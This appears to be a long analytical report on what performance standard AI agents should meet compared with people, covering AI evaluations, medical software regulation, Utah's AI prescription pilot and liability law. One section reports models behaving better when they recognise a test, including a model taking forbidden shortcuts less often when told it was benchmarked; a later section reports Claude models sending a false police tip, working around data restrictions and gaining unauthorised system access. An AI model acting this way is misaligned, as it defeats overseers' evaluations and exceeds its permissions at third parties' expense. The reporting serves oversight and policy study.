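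Statistical choices matter less, though the estimated time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. Fithian also found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take half an hour, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

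Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI research in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that existing baselines were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for meaningful comparisons of humans with AI. One problem is testing too few people. Suppose adjusters' error rates average 3% and typically differ from that average by 1.5 percentage points. The average of five randomly chosen adjusters will then typically be off by about 0.7 points (1.5 ÷ √5), even if each decides thousands of claims. An insurer with a non-inferiority margin of half a point would need to test more adjusters to learn much.

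### From tasks to jobs

An agent can beat people at nearly every task in a job and still do the job worse. Suppose handling an insurance claim involves ten tasks. On each of nine, the agent makes mistakes 1% of the time and a human adjuster 2%. The tenth is noticing when something odd about a claim needs investigation, where the agent fails 20% of the time and the adjuster 5%. A test that counted the tasks on which each did better would favour the agent by nine to one. But if errors are independent and a claim comes out right only when all ten tasks do, the agent gets 27% of claims wrong and the adjuster 21%.

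GDPval and METR's original tasks also leave out part of the job, because someone has already decided what needs doing, written clear instructions and gathered the files. In many jobs these steps are much of the difficulty, since a customer may leave out an important fact or two managers may want different things. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

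In November 2026, METR added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are only a few such tasks, so they are a poor basis for predicting when models will catch up.

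Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its own employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. Naam compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at each company with estimates extrapolated from METR's results, and found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

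These ratios are rough. Employees may use quick tools for easy work and give agents the problems they are stuck on, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, an employer should not assume that an agent that can handle a day-long test task can also handle a day's work in the office.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

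A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had affected a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic published hardly anything about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

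In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This small experiment used only one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

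If agents do behave better when they recognise a test, a larger test will not correct for it. Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if it takes forbidden shortcuts in fewer than 10% of tasks. An agent that takes them in 7% of recognisable tests and 34% of real tasks would pass, and more test cases would only make the company more confident in the wrong rate. The rule of three fails for the same reason. If the agent can tell test files from real ones, handling 3,000 test files without error is little evidence of how it will handle real files.

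People also behave better when someone is watching, but human crash statistics come from ordinary driving. Comparing them with a self-driving car's test performance would be like comparing one driver's everyday record with another's driving exam.

Pre-release tests are still useful for finding faults. An agent that gets too many claims wrong even when it may know it is being tested should not be deployed. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, especially about rule-breaking, which an agent could avoid during a test. Good results are probably more trustworthy as evidence of ability, since recognising a test does not help an agent read a hail report it can't otherwise understand.

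An insurer can make its tests more realistic by giving the agent live claims while human adjusters continue to make the real decisions. The agent then receives the same information it would at work, though it might detect that its decisions have no effect. Next, the insurer could let the agent decide a small, randomly chosen share of claims and leave the rest to adjusters, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. In the earlier non-inferiority example, 20,000 claims in each group were enough.

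### Errors that nobody reports

After release, a self-driving car's serious crashes are easy to detect, but a wrongly refused insurance claim may never be discovered, because many policyholders accept the decision. If only one in five complains, an insurer that counts complaints will find 20 errors where there were 100. Waymo could correct for unreported crashes because NHTSA had estimated how many there were, but nobody has made such an estimate for most office work. People may also complain more readily about software than about a person, or assume that the computer must be right, and either habit would distort the comparison. A panel that rechecks a random sample of decisions by both AI agents and humans avoids this problem, although it costs more than counting complaints.

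There may also be no current human workers to compare the agents with. Waymo's cars share the roads with millions of human drivers, so new data on human driving is still available. But an insurer that replaces all its adjusters has only their old record, which is a poor guide once the mix of claims changes.

The insurer could keep a few adjusters and send them a random 2% of claims. At 10,000 claims a day, they would decide 200, so it would take 100 days to collect the 20,000 human decisions needed for the comparison. If the insurer updated the agent every month, it would make three updates before it had enough human decisions to judge the first version.

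## Which clinician a medical system must match

American regulators compare only some medical software with clinicians before patients encounter it. Those programs must pass a trial against experts. Others need only resemble an older program, and some need no test.

### Three routes to American patients

In 2016 Congress decided that certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before release. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption. Clinical decision support qualifies if it meets four criteria:

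- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines
- it supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient
- the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them

The exemption sets no minimum accuracy, because the clinician is supposed to catch the errors. The law requires that a doctor be able to check the software, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors do so. Suppose a program gives bad advice in 10% of cases. If a doctor checks its reasoning and catches 80% of the errors, bad advice reaches patients in 2% of cases, compared with 8% if a hurried doctor catches only 20%.

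The FDA loosened its reading of the law in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a medical device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that were not in the statute. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will now ease enforcement for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

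Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for such a large change. The next day it also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (the law firm Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). A single recommendation is probably harder to question than a list, because the doctor has to think of the alternatives. So the change relies more on clinicians where their checking may be weakest.

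Most medical software that needs FDA review reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and if they work differently, the new one must be as safe and effective as the old one. The manufacturer may also test its product against clinicians, and the FDA sometimes wants such a study, but the legal comparison is with the existing device.

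If each new device is compared with an earlier device instead of with doctors, approved devices can gradually become worse than doctors. Suppose the first program finds 90% of tumours, radiologists find 88%, and the FDA accepts each new program that is at most two percentage points worse than the one before. The second successor may find only 86%, fewer than the radiologists, and the fifth only 80%. WHO avoided this problem with its tuberculosis software by comparing every new product with the original three.

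A new kind of device has no predecessor to match. The riskiest devices need a fuller approval, but if the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for a De Novo classification, in which the FDA reviews the evidence and creates a category with its own requirements. Later products can then be compared with the first. The FDA has to decide how good the first one must be, and in 2018 it did so for software that makes a diagnosis without a specialist.

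### IDx-DR and the expert reference

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back in 12 months. No specialist looks at the photographs first. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, when about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

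The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They decided beforehand that it should flag at least 85% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of everyone else (its specificity).

To establish who had the disease, the researchers sent a different set of images to a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Its graders had wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's layers, which showed more than the software's images did. The graders' diagnoses counted as the right answers, and the software had to match them only as often as the thresholds required, so it did not have to be as good as the graders.

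Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures were above the thresholds. But with only 198 cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%. A regulator who required the whole interval to be above the threshold, as in a non-inferiority test, would have asked for a larger trial.

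Ordinary eye doctors might have failed the sensitivity threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues cited three earlier studies that compared ophthalmologists' direct eye exams with the same kind of expert photograph reading. The doctors found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. They raised few false alarms, however. In the study with 34% sensitivity (Lin and colleagues, 2002), specificity was 100%.

At those rates, doctors examining the 819 people in the IDx-DR trial would have found 67 of the 198 cases and sent no healthy person to a specialist. The software found 106 more cases but led to 65 unnecessary appointments. That tradeoff looks good when a missed case can mean losing one's sight, though the comparison is rough because the older studies were small and used different patients. "As good as an ophthalmologist" would have been a poor threshold here, since the software was far better at finding cases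 but worse at avoiding unnecessary referrals.

In 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route, based on a comparison with IDx-DR. In this case, the requirements for the device category meant that EyeArt's makers also had to test it on patients against expert readings.

### MASAI and the second radiologist

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether software could take over part of that work. The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

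The final analysis, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered 53,043 women randomly assigned to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram seemed clear. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group.

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arrangement was non-inferior because the upper bound fell just below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that it prevented interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes ratios above 1. A 20% margin would have allowed about 19 extra interval cancers in the AI group, which the researchers judged tolerable for a large saving in radiologists' time.

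Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, so the long-term benefit is smaller, or at least less certain, than the extra detections suggest.

MASAI compared radiologists using software with pairs of radiologists working without it. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so those in the software group may have caught cancers that the software scored as low risk. The trial is therefore not evidence that a hospital could safely let the software clear low-risk mammograms by itself.

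### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, an American health technology company, took none of the three FDA routes when it launched its prescription service in January 2026. Utah, whose "regulatory sandbox" lets the state suspend some of its own rules for AI companies, agreed not to enforce the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed people. Federal law still applies. Doctronic's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). According to the Associated Press, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

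The patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. When experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed, they preferred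 the system's performance in 36.1%. But assessing a new sore throat is a different task from renewing blood pressure tablets that a patient has taken for three years, where the main danger is missing something that has changed.

Human review is due to shrink in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision after it is made, and from then on physicians review 5–10% each month. (Doctronic seems to expect a lighter second stage, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.) The agreement lists the measures the company must report at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no threshold for any of them. The FDA and the makers of IDx-DR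 had agreed on thresholds for that system before its trial.

Much of the system's safety comes from restricting it to a list of about 190 drugs. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list attached to the agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memorandum itself gives kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

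In May the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. It also proposed extra questions about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a physician's visit at about 90 days. The State of Utah's later *Healthcare AI* presentation confirms that one drug came off the list.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI, the first of its kind. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet worked out whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

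### Two different doctors

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, called for the programme's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the programme only after the launch. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

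The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Two weeks later, the AI office argued in a memorandum that requiring Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet. The office said that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives each patient's recent tests little attention, and that pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may give an emergency refill based on past purchases alone.

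The board was therefore describing a careful doctor who reconsiders the treatment at each refill, while the office was describing what busy clinicians often do. Britain faced the same choice with self-driving cars and chose the careful driver as its standard. The office conceded part of the board's case, because a pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them, and because missing information matters most in long-term illness. Under its compromise, Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, but can still serve those who decline.

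The reason for the compromise was access to care. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. But most of those deaths are unrelated to expired prescriptions. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. The pilot has not yet produced evidence that its users take their medicines more reliably.

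### The first results

In May the state published figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

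The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or thought referral appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System referred to a physician | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The system did well in the top row, where physicians agreed with 655 of its 720 renewals. It looks weaker in the middle column. Physicians thought 258 requests needed more attention, and the system flagged 193 of them, or 75%. If the physicians were right, that is the system's sensitivity, and it is below the 85% that IDx-DR had to reach. However, missing a laboratory result is usually less serious than missing eye disease, and the state rated most of the disagreements as mild in risk.

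A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and approved most of them. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. By that standard, the system missed only about 22 requests, and its sensitivity rises to 90%. But Doctronic did not report a second review of the referrals. If second physicians had dismissed the first physicians' concerns about those requests equally often, the numbers of missed and correctly referred requests would shrink in proportion, and the sensitivity would return to 75%.

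No one reported a second review of the 91% of renewals that the first physician had approved, either. Rechecking only the renewals that the first physician questioned would produce high agreement even if the reviews were worthless. If each physician questioned 9% of renewals at random, both would question the same one less than 1% of the time, and the company could report that at least one physician had accepted 99%.

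Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents by about April, three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had, however, reported weaknesses they found by deliberately trying to misuse the system. By the rule of three, even 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%. A physician also checked every renewal first, so there is little evidence of what would have happened without that check. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage and an independent review had begun.

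### Agreement as a test

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the licensing board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe to use independently. The College wanted to know whether the system misses important problems or wrongly refuses drugs, and whether it makes these errors more often for some groups of patients.

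The eye studies show that testing a system by its agreement with doctors can give badly wrong results. Suppose IDx-DR had been judged only against doctors who found 34% of cases and raised no false alarms. Of the 819 people in the trial, those doctors would have flagged 67 and cleared 752. A perfect system would have flagged all 198 people with the disease, so it would have disagreed with the doctors on 131 people and agreed on the other 84%. A program that flagged nobody would have agreed with them on 92%, so a regulator who required 90% agreement would have approved that program and rejected the perfect system.

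Utah has a better version of the test. In its presentation to the licensing board, the state reported that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. If two doctors each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 82% of cases. A system with similarly unrelated errors will also agree with each doctor in 82% of cases if it is right 90% of the time, but in only 74% if it is right 80% of the time. Under these conditions, equal agreement implies equal accuracy.

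The conditions probably do not hold in Utah. Reviewers judged each renewal on the information Doctronic had gathered. If Doctronic fails to ask about a recent fainting spell, the reviewer does not know about it either, and both may approve the drug that caused it. Their errors are then correlated, so their agreement overstates Doctronic's accuracy. Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation they have already seen, which is called automation bias. The Wisconsin graders had better images than IDx-DR had, whereas Doctronic's reviewers may have had little more than Doctronic's notes.

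Disagreement is still a useful warning. When a physician objects to a renewal, the case is worth studying, whoever turns out to be right. An agreement rate also takes little time or money to collect, so it is a practical way to detect that an update has changed a system's behaviour. But an agreement rate is a reasonable acceptance threshold only for decisions on which competent doctors nearly always agree and are nearly always right.

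### What moves the bar

The evidence that a medical system needs depends largely on who acts on its output, whether anyone can undo the result, and what care the patient would otherwise get.

| System | Who acts on the output | Effect of an error | Usual alternative | What it had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt decision support | A clinician who can check the reasoning | The clinician may catch it | The same clinician without advice | No set standard |
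| IDx-DR | The patient and a clinic without an eye specialist | An extra appointment, or a missed case until the next test | Often no eye examination | Fixed thresholds against expert readings |
| Software in MASAI | One or two radiologists | A cancer found later | Two radiologists | Double reading, within 20% |
| Doctronic | A physician at first, later the pharmacist and patient | Up to 90 days on an unsuitable drug, or a gap in treatment | A clinician's renewal, a wait or no renewal | Physicians' judgments, with no set number |

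The first three rows are reasonably consistent with one another. Software that only advises a doctor needs the least evidence. When software replaced a specialist's examination, its makers had to measure it against experts, but it didn't have to be perfect because another test followed a positive result, as with the home HIV kit. In Sweden, where two radiologists already read each woman's scans, the new arrangement had to perform nearly as well as two radiologists.

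Doctronic fits less well. In its last stage, no clinician will see most renewals before the patient takes the drug, so the evidence for it should be closer to the evidence for IDx-DR than to the evidence for an exempt adviser. The limited list of drugs and the shortage of doctors justify some leniency. The case for leniency is stronger for a patient whose antihistamine has run out than for one taking a blood thinner, because a serious bleed cannot be undone. It is also stronger for someone with no doctor than for someone who finds an app more convenient than calling one.

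Utah is already extending the approach. In September it let Nolla Health's system write first prescriptions for acne. A physician must approve each prescription for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. The company's evidence is again an agreement rate, of more than 96%, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Choosing a treatment takes more judgment than renewing one, but a mistake will seldom do lasting damage, because the system excludes severe acne and chooses only treatments applied to the skin, from a preapproved list. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once its system has proved safe. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a system that passed scrutiny for one use is given other uses with less scrutiny.

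Before physicians stop checking Doctronic's renewals in advance, Utah could borrow the design of the IDx-DR trial. A panel of doctors with no tie to the company would review each patient's full medical record and recent test results, interview the patient themselves, and decide without seeing the system's recommendation. The state would set beforehand the share of unsuitable renewals the system must catch, higher for blood thinners than for antihistamines. It could also have ordinary clinicians decide the same requests under their usual time pressure, to measure how often they do what the licensing board says every refill requires.

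## Whether supervision, liability and insurance can replace a higher bar

An employer can retrain or dismiss a clerk who keeps making mistakes, a customer can sue over a mistake, and a prosecutor can charge a clerk who lies. Society tolerates a fair amount of human error partly because these remedies exist. They work less well on an AI agent. A company can retrain or withdraw the agent, but the agent has no money to pay a victim, and the threat of dismissal or prison does not make it more careful. Some people conclude that an agent must make fewer errors than a human from the start. Others think the human standard is enough if the company is held responsible for what the agent does, because the company has enough to lose.

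The second view depends on incentives. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses $1 million of claims a year, and a $300,000 improvement would prevent this. If the insurer has to pay for all the harm, it will make the improvement even if no regulator sets an error rate. But if only one in five policyholders complains, the errors cost the insurer $200,000, and not fixing them is cheaper. A court could restore the incentive by awarding five times the loss to those who complain, though courts rarely do this for ordinary mistakes. Liability can therefore replace a higher bar only where victims discover the harm and can collect compensation.

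### Who pays when a careful company's agent does harm

Lawyers have proposed several rules for holding someone liable when an agent causes harm. They differ most when a company has tested its agent carefully and the agent still harms a customer.

| Legal rule | If a careful person would have avoided the error | If a careful person might have made it too |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability, extended to agents | Company pays | Company does not pay |
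| Negligence by the company | Company does not pay | Company does not pay |
| Comparison with a reasonable machine | Company pays if such a machine would have avoided it | Same test |
| Strict liability | Company pays | Company pays |

Employers are already generally responsible for their staff's careless mistakes at work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the employer normally pays, even if it hired and trained the driver well. Extending this rule, known as vicarious liability, to AI agents would be the closest thing to legal parity, because a customer would have the same claim whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

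Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that applying vicarious liability to AI agents is misplaced. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, but current law treats an agent as a tool, which cannot commit one. A legislature could make agents legal persons, as some scholars propose, but it would then have to define their legal capacity, give them assets and arrange for people to represent them. More simply, courts could ask whether the agent's act would have been careless if an employee had done it. This test works only for jobs that people also do, so it would not help with a case like Knight Capital's router, which sent 90,000 orders a minute.

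For AI agents, courts would also have to drop the exception that usually spares employers from liability for harm employees cause while acting purely for their own purposes, such as hitting a cyclist on a private detour. An agent has no private life, so a company should not avoid liability by arguing that its agent went beyond its instructions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its own negligence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the policy on another page of the website ruled out such refunds after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal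 entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

A rule based on a company's own negligence can leave victims of agents worse off than victims of employees. People often cite the Air Canada case as proof that companies are responsible for what their chatbots say. Under its reasoning, though, the airline might have owed nothing for the wrong answer if it had shown that it tested the chatbot every week and promptly corrected every fault it found. If a clerk had carelessly given the same answer, the airline would have had to pay however well it had trained the clerk.

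### Reasonable machines and missing intentions

Abbott, who defends legal neutrality between people and AI systems, wants courts to judge what the machine did instead of how its maker designed it. If the maker shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, the victim would have to prove that the machine acted less carefully than that person would have. Once machines are usually safer than people, Abbott would make the reasonable machine the standard for both. A human driver could then be negligent for causing a crash that a self-driving car would have avoided.

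Judging single acts is a problem because machines and people fail in different situations. A self-driving car might prevent nine crashes that a careful driver would have had, then crash by driving into a closed lane that any careful driver would have noticed. Judged by human standards, its maker pays for the tenth crash and gets no credit for preventing the other nine. Comparing the car with other machines avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which machine to use for the comparison. If it is the best system on the market, an agent that was acceptable in January could be negligent by June. If it is the average system, any weakness that most systems share counts as reasonable.

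Some wrongs also depend on what a person knew or intended. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which an agent that invents a fact may not have in the legal sense. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that a company could escape such laws by replacing its staff with software. They propose holding agents to objective standards, which either presume intention from the agent's behaviour or require that behaviour to be reasonable. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower a company's duty of care.

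The main objection is that intention often separates a serious wrong from a minor one. A salesperson who deceives a customer deserves a harsher penalty than one who misremembers a price. If courts presume that every false statement by an agent was deliberate, companies will pay fraud damages for ordinary errors. But if they ask only whether the company was careless, a company whose system misleads thousands of customers will be penalized as if a clerk had forgotten a price. Ayres and Balkin's rule against a lower duty of care is useful under either approach, but it doesn't settle which penalty a court should choose.

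Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. This gives victims the most protection, but it can discourage companies from using a safer agent. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year, 60 of them through carelessness, and each injury costs $100,000. Their employer is liable only for the careless injuries, so it pays $6 million. Self-driving vehicles that injured only 70 people would cost the same employer $7 million under strict liability, which gives it a reason to keep the more dangerous human drivers. This is one of Abbott's reasons for preferring negligence. The problem would disappear if employers were strictly liable for human drivers too.

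Herbosch also warns that a company that has to bear all the harm from an agent may deploy too little when most of the benefits go to others, as with a free night line for patients. Herbosch thinks tort law needs adjusting for such cases and for very complex systems, but not replacing. One adjustment would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American courts hold makers liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful, whereas a claim about a bad design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed.

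The European Union is moving towards strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Since many people expect more of machines than of humans, courts could end up applying a stricter standard to agents even if no regulator chose one. The directive covers injuries and damage to property, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose insurance claim an agent wrongly refused.

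For jobs that people also do, extending the employer's liability rule to agents seems fairest, because it gives victims the same claim against the same company. Strict liability is easier to justify where an agent poses a danger that no employee did.

### The false police tip

Applying the same liability rules to AI agents and employees assumes that both go wrong in roughly the same ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. During tests and internal work, Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world impact.

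On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It filled in the police department's form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

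Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A temporary worker with the same list would almost certainly have known not to make up a witness statement, and employers rely on workers knowing this without being told. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for someone to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip at the time, so it is hard to see who could have committed that crime. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are meant for gaps like this.

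*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for communications technology), attributes many failures to people who treat agents like employees, giving them vague tasks and a lot of freedom. It recommends treating agents as "regulated contractors", which get explicit tasks and must show that they kept to them. Anthropic's list was explicit, but it listed only prohibitions, and the model did something that was not on it. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. With permission only to read pages, the model could not have sent the tip, but it also could not have done any task that required using a form.

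The delay is as worrying as the tip. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A company can keep a record of everything its agent does, which no employer has for its staff, but that record is of no use until someone searches it.

Incidents are hard to find at this scale. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, which would have taken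 a person about 80 working years at one a minute. The search found no further cases of similar severity, which is reassuring, but Claude may have the same blind spots as the Claude models it was checking.

These more serious incidents are also a poor test of how agents differ from people. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A human expert with the same instructions might have carried on for a while too.

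Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo when it restricted its whole fleet, Anthropic could act on every copy at once, but it did so more than two months after the false tip.

### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's insiders

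Companies have begun to write down how far they trust their agents. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that will guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

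Few employers hold people to this in practice. Managers normally expect staff to use some judgment about which rules matter. Workers who want to protest without striking sometimes "work to rule", following every regulation to the letter, and work slows drastically. An employee may also argue with an order to stop, or resign over it. Microsoft's code is therefore stricter than the human standard for conduct, though it sets no error rate.

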